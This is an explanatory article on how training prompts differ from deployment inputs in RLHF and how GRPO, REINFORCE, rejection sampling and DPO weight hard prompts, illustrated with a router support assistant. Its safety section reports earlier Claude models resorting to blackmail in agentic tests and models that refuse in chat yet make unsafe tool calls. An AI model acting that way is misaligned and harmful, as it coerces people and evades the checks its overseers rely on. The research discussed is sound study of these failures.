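# Distribution shift between training and deployment in reinforcement learning from human feedback: how the finetuning algorithm treats hard prompts

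## Where training and deployment differ

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) finetunes a language model using people's judgments of its answers. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can describe what makes it good. During finetuning, the model responds to a fixed collection of prompts. A prompt is all the text the model is given to respond to, including any earlier turns of the conversation. After release, the prompts, called deployment inputs, come from users, software tools and the model's own earlier outputs. A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of inputs in training and the mix in deployment. Some shift is almost unavoidable because developers don't have the deployment inputs before release. The size of the shift and the harm it does depend partly on which prompts developers collect and which algorithm they use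 to finetune the model on them.

### The pipeline, for a customer-support assistant

Suppose a company that sells home internet routers wants an assistant to answer its customers' messages. It starts with a base model, which has learned only to continue text and may well respond to a question with a similar question. Support staff write good answers to a few thousand customer messages, and the company trains the model to imitate them. Next, the model drafts two answers to the same message, and a member of staff marks the better one. The company uses many such comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to assign a numerical score to any answer given its prompt. Finally, the assistant answers another set of messages, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, after which the company releases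 the assistant.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces this recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Each of these datasets can miss what users later ask. Newer recipes have more stages and so more datasets. To build its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, then finetuned on about 800,000 selected samples (three quarters reasoning, one quarter general queries), then ran a second round of reinforcement learning on a mixture of both.

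In the classic recipe the last stage looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the model's answer and $r$ the reward. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The whole expression is an average over $D$, the company's training prompts, rather than over the messages customers send.

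### The algorithms in plain terms

Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains a model to assign high probability to example responses. It uses the same next-word prediction loss as pretraining, except that developers usually leave out the words of the prompt, so the model learns to write responses rather than prompts.

In rejection-sampling finetuning, the model produces its own demonstrations. It generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model or a checking program selects the best or the correct ones, and SFT trains the model on only those.

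Policy-gradient methods also learn from bad answers. They raise the probability of responses that score above a baseline and lower the probability of those that score below it. REINFORCE is the simplest, and its baseline can simply be the average reward in the batch. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains an extra network to predict the reward, uses that prediction as its baseline, and limits how much the updates on one batch can change the probability of any word. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no extra network. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. All three methods are designed to be on-policy, meaning they train on responses sampled from the current version of the model, but in practice developers often take a few steps on one batch before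 sampling again.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the staff's existing comparisons, without a separate reward model or fresh samples. It widens the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the model. These answers often come from an earlier version of the model or from other models, so ordinary DPO is not on-policy.

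### Three gaps

The most familiar difference is between the prompts used for finetuning and those users send after release. The router company takes its prompts from an archive of support emails, mostly in English, written in full sentences about last year's hardware. After release, the assistant receives half-sentences typed on a phone, pasted error logs, questions about a router that did not exist when the archive closed, and messages from people trying to talk it into a free replacement. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats the user's prompt as the starting state of a decision process and points out that this state can be any conceivable text, so the model has to rely heavily on generalisation. So does the reward model, which gives inaccurate scores to inputs unlike its training data. If the finetuning prompts differ too much from those in the staff's comparisons,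 the assistant learns from unreliable scores even before release.

Even a flawless reward would not close this gap. *AI Alignment*, a survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), describes an experiment with the video game CoinRun in which an agent was trained on levels where the coin sat at the far end. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The support assistant could go wrong in the same way. If every customer in the archive who asked for a refund was entitled to one, an assistant that has learned to grant refunds and one that has learned to apply the refund policy would earn identical rewards in training, but they would respond differently to a customer who asked for a refund without being entitled to it.

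Even if the company gets the mix right, with router faults making up five per cent of both training prompts and real messages, the algorithm can undo the match, because some prompts move the model's parameters more than others. The effective training distribution is the mix of prompts after weighting each by its influence on the parameters, and it can differ considerably from the dataset's mix, which counts every prompt equally. Under GRPO, if all eight sampled answers to "Where is my parcel?" are correct and earn the same reward, each reward equals the group's mean, so the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. Under rejection-sampling finetuning with a strict checker, a fault report that the model never diagnoses correctly contributes no training example.

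Prompts can gain unequal influence even earlier, when the reward model is trained. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked annotators to rank between four and nine answers per prompt, and each ranking was split into pairs for comparison. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so if every pair counted equally, a prompt with nine answers would have six times the weight of a prompt with four. OpenAI averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs to prevent this. Lambert explains that OpenAI also did so because the reward model overfit when such closely related pairs were shuffled through the dataset.

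The remaining difference appears only after release, when the assistant's answers begin to change what people ask it. A curt reply brings a second, angrier message, and the curt reply is now part of the prompt. If the assistant always asks for a serial number, regular customers start to include one in their first line. When a system's outputs change its own inputs, the change is called an auto-induced distribution shift. The standard formulation of RLHF excludes this shift because developers draw each prompt from a dataset, the episode ends after the model answers, and the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The model therefore gets no reward for steering the customer, though it could if developers rewarded the outcome of whole conversations. Ji and colleagues note that a model whose reward comes from human supervisors can also influence their judgments, for instance by giving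 answers that are difficult to assess.

Training and use can also differ in ways unrelated to the mix of inputs, which better prompts would not fix. Chaudhari and colleagues describe an "objective mismatch" in pretrained models, which have learned the statistics of text, while users want help with their own goals. They also observe that the people who judge a finished model may differ from the people whose preferences shaped its reward. For example, support staff may favour an answer that closes the ticket, while the customer wants one that fixes the router.

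### Hard prompts and low-reward prompts

Hard prompts are easily confused with low-reward prompts. A hard prompt has a low pass rate $p$, the probability that one sampled response is correct or acceptable. Whether a prompt is hard depends on the model, and it can stop being hard during training. Developers estimate $p$ by sampling, but the estimate is rough when $p$ is low. For example, a model that solves a problem one time in twenty will fail all of sixteen attempts about 44 per cent of the time. A low-reward prompt is one whose responses score low on average under a reward model. This may be because the prompt is difficult or because the reward model happens to give low scores to prompts of that kind.

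In the support example, a report that the connection has dropped at two every morning since the last update is probably a hard prompt, because most of the assistant's diagnoses will be wrong. A request for a refund a month after the deadline is easy, because the assistant declines politely and correctly nearly every time, but the scores for those refusals may all be low.

They can be low without any error in the reward model's training, and the reason lies in the comparisons. Staff choose between two answers to the same message. The usual reward model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

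$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Scores of 2 and 1 for two diagnoses of the fault give a probability of about 73 per cent that staff prefer the first. Scores of −4 and −5 for two refusals give the same probability. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt does not change the fit to the comparisons, so the data cannot determine whether a refusal at −4 is worse than a diagnosis at 1. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, advises developers to judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, and not to read the raw score as an absolute measure.

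The effect of the arbitrary constant depends on how the developer uses the scores. GRPO removes it by subtracting the mean score of the answers to the same prompt. REINFORCE with one baseline for the whole batch keeps it. The constant then cancels on average over many samples, but in any single update it can make a good refusal less likely because refusals as a class score around −4. The risk is greater when developers use raw scores to select data. If the company discards every prompt whose average reward falls below some threshold, or finetunes on the top tenth of answers pooled across all prompts, the constant helps determine which prompts remain. The refund requests could disappear from training entirely, even though the assistant handles them well and customers will keep sending them.

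One remedy would be to ask annotators to compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical requirement that both responses answer the same prompt. It also shows that, if scores for each prompt are normally distributed, pairs drawn across prompts differ more in reward on average than pairs from the same prompt, which can make the annotations more accurate. Enough of these comparisons would put the rewards for all prompts on one scale. But support staff would have to judge whether a fair refusal is better than a mediocre diagnosis, and they might not do so consistently.

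### Learned and verifiable rewards

A learned reward comes from a model trained on human preferences, while a verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the answer. Lambert contrasts explaining opportunity cost, which must be judged for clarity and completeness, with summing the primes below 20, where a few lines of code can confirm that the answer is 77. For programming tasks, the check is usually a set of tests that the model's code must pass. The router company could use a program to check whether the assistant quoted the right refund amount, but it would need a learned reward for the tone of the apology.

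Most controlled evidence on hard prompts comes from experiments with verifiable rewards, where a checker marks each answer right or wrong. Experimenters favour these rewards because the pass rate has a definite meaning and can be estimated without paying annotators. Before training starts, many developers of reasoning models sample perhaps 16 answers to each problem and keep the problems that the model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. To apply the same filter to an open-ended task, such as writing an apology, they would first have to decide which score counts as acceptable. A checker also makes bad results easier to interpret. A model trained against a learned reward may fail because the prompts were hard or because it found answers that the reward model overrates, and using a checker removes the second explanation.

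In mathematics, eight answers to one problem often get the same score because all are right or all are wrong, and much of the research on hard prompts concerns these ties. Scores from a learned reward model almost never tie, so GRPO would compute an update even for eight equally good apologies, based on differences that may be only noise. A finding about hard mathematics problems is therefore evidence about the support assistant only if we assume that the learned reward separates good answers from bad ones about as cleanly as a checker does, and that assumption is weakest for hard or unfamiliar messages.

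The company needs to know which combination of algorithm and prompts gives acceptable behaviour on deployment inputs. Lambert considers the data, including the prompts, more important than the algorithm. Comparisons that hold the data fixed tend to find policy-gradient methods only slightly ahead of DPO, and he considers the choice among DPO's many variants far less important than the starting model and the data. That is a sensible default, but it treats the two choices as too separate, because the algorithm affects which prompts the model learns from. With the same archive of emails, a model trained with GRPO may learn nothing from the parcel questions, while one trained with SFT still learns from them by imitation.

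## Choosing training prompts that match real use

Before release, the router company can compare its training prompts with the nearest substitutes for customers' messages, which are support emails, questions typed into the help pages and conversations from a small trial. After release, it can sample real conversations if customers have agreed and someone removes their personal details. The company should sample at random from any of these sources, because the conversations staff chose to save will include too many strange ones.

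### Comparing the two mixes

Staff sort a sample of real prompts by task, length, language, number of earlier turns and whether a good answer needs a tool, such as order lookup. They sort the training prompts the same way and compare each category's share of the two sets. A language model can do the sorting if staff spot-check its labels. Combinations of attributes matter too, because a training set may have plenty of long conversations and plenty of tool use but no long conversation in which the assistant uses a tool.

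Crossing every attribute with every other soon becomes impractical, though. Five tasks, three lengths, two languages and yes-or-no labels for earlier turns and for tools make 120 combinations, so a sample of 500 messages averages about four in each. The company would do better to cross only the two or three attributes it expects to interact. Rare groups still need a bigger sample. If one message in 200 is of a particular kind, a sample of 500 has an 8 per cent chance of containing none.

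Suppose the comparison gives the shares below. Accuracy is the proportion of the assistant's answers that staff accept, and within each group it is the same for archived and new messages.

| Group of messages | Share of training prompts | Share of deployment inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and parcels, one message | 50% | 20% | 95% |
| Router faults, one message | 30% | 25% | 80% |
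| Router faults, long conversation with error logs | 15% | 35% | 60% |
| Requests that need a tool, such as refunds | 5% | 20% | 50% |

Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by share:

$$A=\sum_g w_g\,a_g,$$

where $w_g$ is the share of group $g$ and $a_g$ its accuracy. On the training mix this gives 47.5 + 24 + 9 + 2.5 = 83 per cent. On the deployment mix it gives 19 + 20 + 21 + 10 = 70 per cent. The assistant has not become worse at anything. Customers just send more of the messages that it handles badly.

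The company can use the same sum to predict overall accuracy before release, without retraining anything. Weighting its existing test results by the deployment shares gives 70 per cent. This forecast fails if the test set has no examples of some group, or if accuracy within a group changes. For example, if the long fault reports in the archive concern last year's router and customers now own a new one, accuracy in the third row may be well below 60 per cent, and the company can't detect this by reweighting old results.

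The company should also adjust the mix of requests in its training set rather than copy the customers' mix exactly. Refund requests probably deserve more than their 20 per cent share, because a wrongly issued refund costs the company more than a muddled reply about a parcel. The assistant already answers parcel questions well, so they could take up less.

### Where published pipelines got their prompts

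OpenAI had the same shortage of real prompts when it built InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain that customers seldom sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so OpenAI asked its annotators to write the first prompts. Some were based on uses people had described when applying for access. Most later prompts came from customers trying early InstructGPT models in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from any user and never split a user's prompts between training and testing, so the test measured performance on new customers. It used no data from customers running the models in production, so the mix was closer to what people try out than to what finished products send. More than 96 per cent of it was in English.

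Even this imperfect sample served customers far better than a much larger set of academic tasks. OpenAI finetuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two compilations of public language-processing datasets. Annotators compared each model's answers to customers' prompts with those of a GPT-3 model finetuned on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. They preferred the FLAN model's answers about 30 per cent of the time and the T0 model's about 27 per cent. All three models learned by SFT, without a reward, so the difference came from the data. Classification and question answering, which are common in public datasets because they are easy to score, made up about 18 per cent of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. The mismatch in tasks may not explain the whole gap, since the annotators came from the team that had written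 the demonstrations.

Meta relied on annotators instead of customers for Llama 2's finetuning data. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta set aside millions of third-party examples in favour of 27,540 demonstrations from its own vendors, none of which used data from Meta's users. For the preference data, annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two answers. The resulting 1.4 million comparisons averaged 3.9 turns per dialogue, against 3.0 in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 1.0 in several other public sets. Annotators can evidently supply long conversations when a developer asks for them, but this doesn't show whether those conversations resemble users' own.

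Meta also faced a shift in the answers, because each new version of the chat model produced answers unlike those its reward model had been trained on. This shift could quickly reduce the reward model's accuracy, so Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones from the latest version before each round of finetuning.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the most detailed recent accounts. Its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, was trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning using a variant of GRPO. WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots, supplied about 4 per cent of the 2.27 million SFT examples for the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version, 20 per cent of the DPO prompts and 7 per cent of the reinforcement learning prompts. More than 60 per cent of the SFT examples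 were mathematics or code. Many of these repeated the same problem with up to 16 different solutions, so a single maths problem could count 16 times as much as a user's question.

The developers filtered WildChat because they did not assume it matched what their own users would want. They sorted its prompts by topic, using a taxonomy OpenAI had devised for user queries, then removed or thinned out irrelevant ones, such as requests for images and excess greetings. They thought the model behaved better afterwards, but they judged this on a small test they had written themselves. They also cut every role-play character to at most ten appearances, because in an intermediate set of 57,819 chat prompts, a character called Natsuki appeared 1,284 times and three others about a thousand times each. A few enthusiasts can probably account for much of any log of real use, which is a reason to cap prompts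 per user, as OpenAI did.

The Olmo developers also measured what some kinds of prompt contributed. They used SFT to finetune a model on 100,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the run with up to 100,000 more examples from one other source. Adding WildChat and a similar collection raised the score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, from 19.0 to 38.5, but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 28.7. Adding prompts with precise instructions raised the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows such instructions, from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered the coding score to 25.0. In both cases, the model improved most on the kind of prompt that the developers added and got worse at coding.

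Reinforcement learning produced a similar trade-off. When the developers trained only on precise instructions, with a verifiable reward, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores. Training on a mixture of domains, with a language model judging the chat answers, kept both scores high. Training reward was a poor guide to which model would be better in use. The single-domain runs earned higher training rewards than the mixed run did on the same domains, but the mixed run did at least as well on the later benchmarks.

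For a second model, Olmo 3 Instruct, the developers raised general chat from 20 to 29 per cent of the reinforcement learning prompts, with everyday advice and factual questions in mind. They also added examples of tool use to the SFT data. The examples recorded with real tools all have a single user message followed by several steps with the tools, so none shows a customer changing her mind after the second lookup. *CM2* (2026), which presents a method for training models to use tools over long conversations, instead favoured complex dialogues. It filtered 310,000 synthetic dialogues down to 30,000, then kept 8,000 complex ones for reinforcement learning, dropping simpler cases such as those with one turn or one tool. A language model provided the reward by checking each dialogue against a list of criteria. Selecting complex dialogues would suit the router company's long fault reports but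 neglect the customer who only wants one order looked up.

### Labelling difficulty

Two fault reports of the same length and in the same language can differ greatly in difficulty. The usual way to measure difficulty is to sample $n$ responses to each prompt from the checkpoint (the saved version of the model) where reinforcement learning will start, then divide the number of acceptable responses, $k$, by $n$. The result, $\hat p=k/n$, estimates how easy the prompt is for that model under those sampling settings. A difficulty label from a stronger model would make many prompts look easier than they are for the model in training.

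Developers define "hard" prompts differently. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, they sampled eight responses per prompt at the same temperature (a setting that controls how varied the samples are) as in the later training. They then removed every prompt with six or more passing responses, a pass rate above 62.5 per cent. *TableGPT-R1* (2025) describes a model for working with tables, whose developers score five responses per prompt from the current model. They resample the prompts until 20 per cent are of high difficulty (a mean score below 0.3), 60 per cent medium and 20 per cent low. In *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025), the developers discard prompts that the model never solves and vary the upper limit by task, from a pass rate of 80 per cent down to 40 per cent for instructions. The pipeline in *Vela* (2026) keeps tasks whose mean score over four responses lies between 0.2 and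 0.8. It measures that score with the model's extended reasoning switched off, although the same model reasons at length when it later writes some of the training examples. A later section covers what happens when developers drop the hardest prompts.

Raw reward-model scores are not comparable across prompts, so for open-ended requests the support company needs a person, or a judge whose decisions it has checked against people's, to decide whether each answer is acceptable.

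A label from eight samples is also very noisy. If the samples are independent, a prompt with a true pass rate of $p$ has a $(1-p)^8$ chance of no successes. For $p=0.1$ that is $0.9^8\approx 0.43$, so about 43% of such prompts look impossible. Labels for easy prompts are noisy too, as the chances of crossing Olmo's limit show.

| True pass rate | No success in eight | Six or more successes in eight |
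|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% | under 1% |
| 0.1 | 43% | under 1% |
| 0.25 | 10% | under 1% |
| 0.5 | under 1% | 14% |
| 0.75 | under 1% | 68% |
| 0.9 | under 1% | 96% |

Filtering would discard as too easy about one in seven of the prompts the model solves half the time, and would keep about a third of those it solves three-quarters of the time. If the model fails a prompt eight times in a row, its pass rate on that prompt could still be as high as about 0.31, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

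Suppose the support company has 200 fault reports that the assistant can never diagnose and 300 that it diagnoses correctly one time in ten. About 129 of the 300 will show no success in eight tries. If the company then deletes every prompt labelled zero, 39 per cent of the deleted prompts are ones the model could have learned from. The company would need 29 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1. Sampling 29 answers to every prompt would be wasteful, but the company could start with eight and sample more only for the prompts with no successes.

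The company should not trust the label on any one fault report, but the average over a group is much more reliable. Eight samples for each of 200 reports make 1,600 answers, which is enough to tell whether the archive's fault reports are easier on average than the customers'.

### How labels go stale

More samples make the difficulty label less noisy, but it still becomes outdated as training changes the model. Suppose the model solved a prompt 60 per cent of the time when its developers labelled it as medium difficulty. If training raises the true rate to 95 per cent, the prompt keeps its medium label, but eight sampled answers will all be correct about 66 per cent of the time. When they are, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from the reward.

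*Train at Moving Edge* (2026) studies prompt selection for mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The method first selects prompts by the model's past performance on them, then checks the selection against the current model. Most of the prompts that passed the first stage but failed the second were relatively easy. The paper concludes that past performance is not reliable enough to filter on alone.

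The harm from stale labels is less clear. To save computing time, the Olmo developers did not relabel the prompts for their 32-billion-parameter model and started with the set they had filtered for the 7-billion-parameter one. They compensated during training by sampling until each batch was full of prompts whose answers had received different rewards. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter SFT model twice, once on prompts filtered with its own pass rates and once on prompts filtered with the pass rates of the version that had also been through DPO. Performance was similar. When two versions of a model are closely related, using labels from one to train the other may therefore do little harm, but it would be rash to expect the same after a long run of reinforcement learning.

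Anyone who reuses a published prompt set needs to know which model its pass rates were measured on. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) recommends that every release list the source of the prompts, the filter, the program or model that checked the answers, the pass rate for each base model, and the date of the estimate.

### Safety training on chat prompts

The last row of the support table, where the assistant has to use a tool, had the largest proportional shortfall in training. Anthropic found a similar gap in its own safety training. Earlier Claude models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests that gave them an opportunity to misbehave while using tools. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a study from May 2026, gives two possible explanations. The rewards in training may have accidentally encouraged the behaviour, or the pretrained model may already have had the tendency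 and later training failed to remove it. A longer account on the company's alignment blog adds a third possibility, bad generalisation from training meant to improve the model's abilities.

Anthropic now mainly blames gaps in its safety training. When it trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment data was ordinary chat-based RLHF with no tool use. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but models acting through tools fell back on tendencies from pretraining. The finding is relevant here because it concerns RLHF in a production model rather than math problems with checkable answers.

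According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic found that teaching principles together with examples of good behaviour worked better than examples alone. Anthropic says its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards have scored perfectly on the test. But it changed its training methods as well as its data, so the improvement does not show how much a better mix of prompts would achieve by itself. The diagnosis is plausible, but it is Anthropic's own interpretation of its past training.

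Outside researchers have found the same split between chat and tools in finished models. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave 384 harmful requests to each of five open-weight models, first as plain chat and then with tools available. Of the requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10 per cent (Command R 7B) and 52 per cent (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting. Command R's rate was low because it rarely called tools. It did so on only 11 per cent of the harmful requests, and every call was unsafe. An explicit safety reminder in the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message) reduced failures from 25 to 3 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63 to 39 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

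Gupta and colleagues did not vary the training prompts, so these numbers cannot establish that the prompts caused the failure. The tool versions of the requests also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. But we would expect this result if a model had learned to refuse in words and had seldom practised declining to use a tool. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in current frontier models that control robots, though with small samples and one wording per task.

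The obvious remedy is for the support company to add refund requests where the assistant can use the refund tool but shouldn't. A handful of such tasks may not be enough. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares models trained to imitate a teacher that carried out tasks safely with models trained to imitate one that ignored safety. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new ones, apparently because what counts as safe depends on the task in a complicated way. An assistant that has learned when to withhold a refund may still reset a router for someone who doesn't own it. To find this out, the company would have to leave some kinds of tool request out of training entirely and test the assistant on them.

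## How much each algorithm lets a prompt count

After the company chooses its prompts, the finetuning algorithm determines how much each one changes the model. We can calculate this exactly for a single prompt if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The calculation covers the first update on freshly sampled answers. It leaves out the penalty for drifting from the reference model and the clipping that PPO and GRPO use to limit later updates on the same batch.

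### The pull of one prompt

For any answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, let $s(y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. This gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters $\theta$ to make that answer more likely. Let $\bar s_+$ be its average over the model's correct answers and $\bar s_-$ its average over the wrong ones, and define

$$d=\bar s_+-\bar s_-.$$

A step along $d$ shifts probability from wrong answers to correct ones. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so the average of $s(y)$ over the model's own answers is zero. With a pass rate of $p$, this means

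$$p\,\bar s_++(1-p)\,\bar s_-=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar s_+=(1-p)\,d\quad\text{and}\quad \bar s_-=-p\,d.$$

REINFORCE multiplies each answer's gradient by its reward $R$ minus a baseline $b$. The baseline cancels on average, because $s(y)$ averages to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,s(y)\big]=p\,\bar s_+=p(1-p)\,d.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the model is right half the time. It is small for hard prompts because the model rarely produces a correct answer to reinforce, and small for easy ones because correct answers already have nearly all the probability.

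In rejection-sampling finetuning, a prompt's pull depends on how the developer weights the correct answers. If every correct answer has the same weight, the expected pull per sampled answer is $p\,\bar s_+$, which is again $p(1-p)d$. If the developer averages over each prompt's correct answers, so that every prompt with at least one success counts equally, the pull is $\bar s_+=(1-p)d$. Both versions are in use for mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, sum the loss over all the answers they keep. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, average within each prompt first.

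GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes the factor. In a very large group the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the pull becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,d}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;d.$$

Real groups are small. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the exact update when $k$ of $G$ sampled answers are correct. The group's standard deviation is then $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Each correct answer gets the weight $(1-k/G)/\sigma$ and each wrong one gets $-(k/G)/\sigma$. Averaging the weighted gradients over the group gives

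$$g=\sigma\,(\hat s_+-\hat s_-),$$

where $\hat s_+$ and $\hat s_-$ are the average gradients of the correct and wrong answers in the sample. The update is still proportional to $\sigma$ after GRPO has divided by it, because without the division it would be proportional to $\sigma^2$.

### What each algorithm maximises

Suppose an algorithm maximises some function $h(p)$ of the pass rate, averaged over the training prompts. The gradient for one prompt is the slope $h'(p)$ times the gradient of $p$, or $h'(p)\,p(1-p)\,d$. We can use this to find $h$ for each algorithm. REINFORCE maximises $p$ itself. GRPO with large groups maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, whose slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Rejection sampling with equal weight per prompt maximises $\log p$, whose slope is $1/p$.

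Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive the same three functions. They get the logarithm for rejection sampling because they define the method as averaging over each prompt's correct answers. They cite Xiong and colleagues as an example, but the loss in that paper gives every correct answer the same weight, which corresponds to $p$. Davis and Recht also give the exact function for a limited number of samples $M$. Its slope is $\big(1-(1-p)^M\big)/p$, which is the slope of the logarithm multiplied by the chance that at least one of the $M$ answers is correct.

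A rise of five percentage points in one prompt's pass rate increases the three functions by different amounts. REINFORCE's objective gains 0.05 wherever the prompt started. The logarithm gains 0.69 when the pass rate goes from 5 to 10 per cent, but only 0.05 when it goes from 90 to 95 per cent. The arcsine function gains 0.19 in both of those cases and 0.10 when the pass rate goes from 47.5 to 52.5 per cent, so it gives more weight to improvements near either end than to those in the middle.

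Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain $p$. They observe that all of them have the same optimum if the model is flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly, and compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard losses for classification. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) makes a similar point about an arcsine objective in a related setting, but adds that training may take a different path to the optimum. The path matters to the router company because it will stop training long before the assistant gets everything right, and by then the choice of function will have affected which customers' problems the assistant got better at solving.

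### What eight samples change

The table gives the factor that multiplies $d$ for a hard prompt, a half-solved prompt and an easy one. Only comparisons along a row are meaningful, because a developer can scale a whole row up or down by changing the learning rate.

| Algorithm | $p=0.05$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, or rejection sampling that keeps every correct answer | 0.048 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
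| GRPO, very large group | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| GRPO, eight answers | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Rejection sampling, equal weight per prompt, unlimited answers | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Rejection sampling, equal weight per prompt, eight answers | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

With eight answers, GRPO's pull on the hard prompt is only about half its large-group value. The main reason is the zero-variance group, in which all the answers get the same reward and the reward gives no gradient. Its probability is

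$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

For a group of $G=8$ answers, the chance that all pass or all fail is about 66 per cent at a pass rate of $p=0.05$, 0.8 per cent at $p=0.5$ and 43 per cent at $p=0.9$. Bay and Yearick calculate that a half-solved prompt needs 11 answers to reach 95 per cent of the pull it would have in a large group, while a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 needs 69.

Small samples also remove much of the difference between the algorithms on very hard prompts. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, eight samples give factors of about 0.001 for REINFORCE, 0.0026 for GRPO and 0.008 for rejection sampling with equal weights. All three factors are now proportional to the success rate $p$, and they are zero when $p$ is zero. When each factor is divided by the same algorithm's factor for a prompt the model solves half the time, the result for GRPO is about 1.4 times that for REINFORCE,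 and the result for rejection sampling with equal weights is about four times that for REINFORCE.

Zero-variance groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each problem. On a given step, 44 per cent of prompts would give no gradient with groups of eight, and 17 per cent still would with groups of 64. They say that no group size would help with 11.2 per cent of the problems, because the model solved them either every time or never. This claim is too strong, since a problem the model failed 64 times could still have a true pass rate of more than 4 per cent.

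*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports a similar result from a training experiment with verifiable rewards. With eight answers per prompt, the hardest prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 steps per run, against 5.26 for easy prompts. When a hard prompt did contribute, the average value of $1/\sigma$ was about 17 per cent larger than for an easy one, so GRPO's division by $\sigma$ was not suppressing it. But the net update is proportional to $\sigma$, so hard prompts probably had a slightly weaker effect even on those steps. Most of the difference in effect still came from how rarely hard prompts received both right and wrong answers.

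Replacing zero-variance groups with mixed ones, as the Olmo 3 developers did, makes better use of each batch. It doesn't change the prompts' relative influence if the replacements come at random from the same dataset, because a hard prompt still counts only when its own group is mixed. Sampling new answers to the same prompt until the group is mixed would give hard prompts more relative influence. GRPO's factor at $p=0.05$ would rise from 0.12 to about 0.35, against 0.47 at $p=0.5$, but each mixed group at $p=0.05$ would take about three attempts, or 24 answers.

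REINFORCE treats a uniform group differently if its baseline is the average reward of the whole batch. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, they score below the baseline, and the update makes them all less likely. This helps a little on average, because some of the probability taken from wrong answers goes to correct ones. But a single update can't direct that probability toward correct answers specifically, because none of the eight samples is correct.

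### Samples kept and size of the gradient

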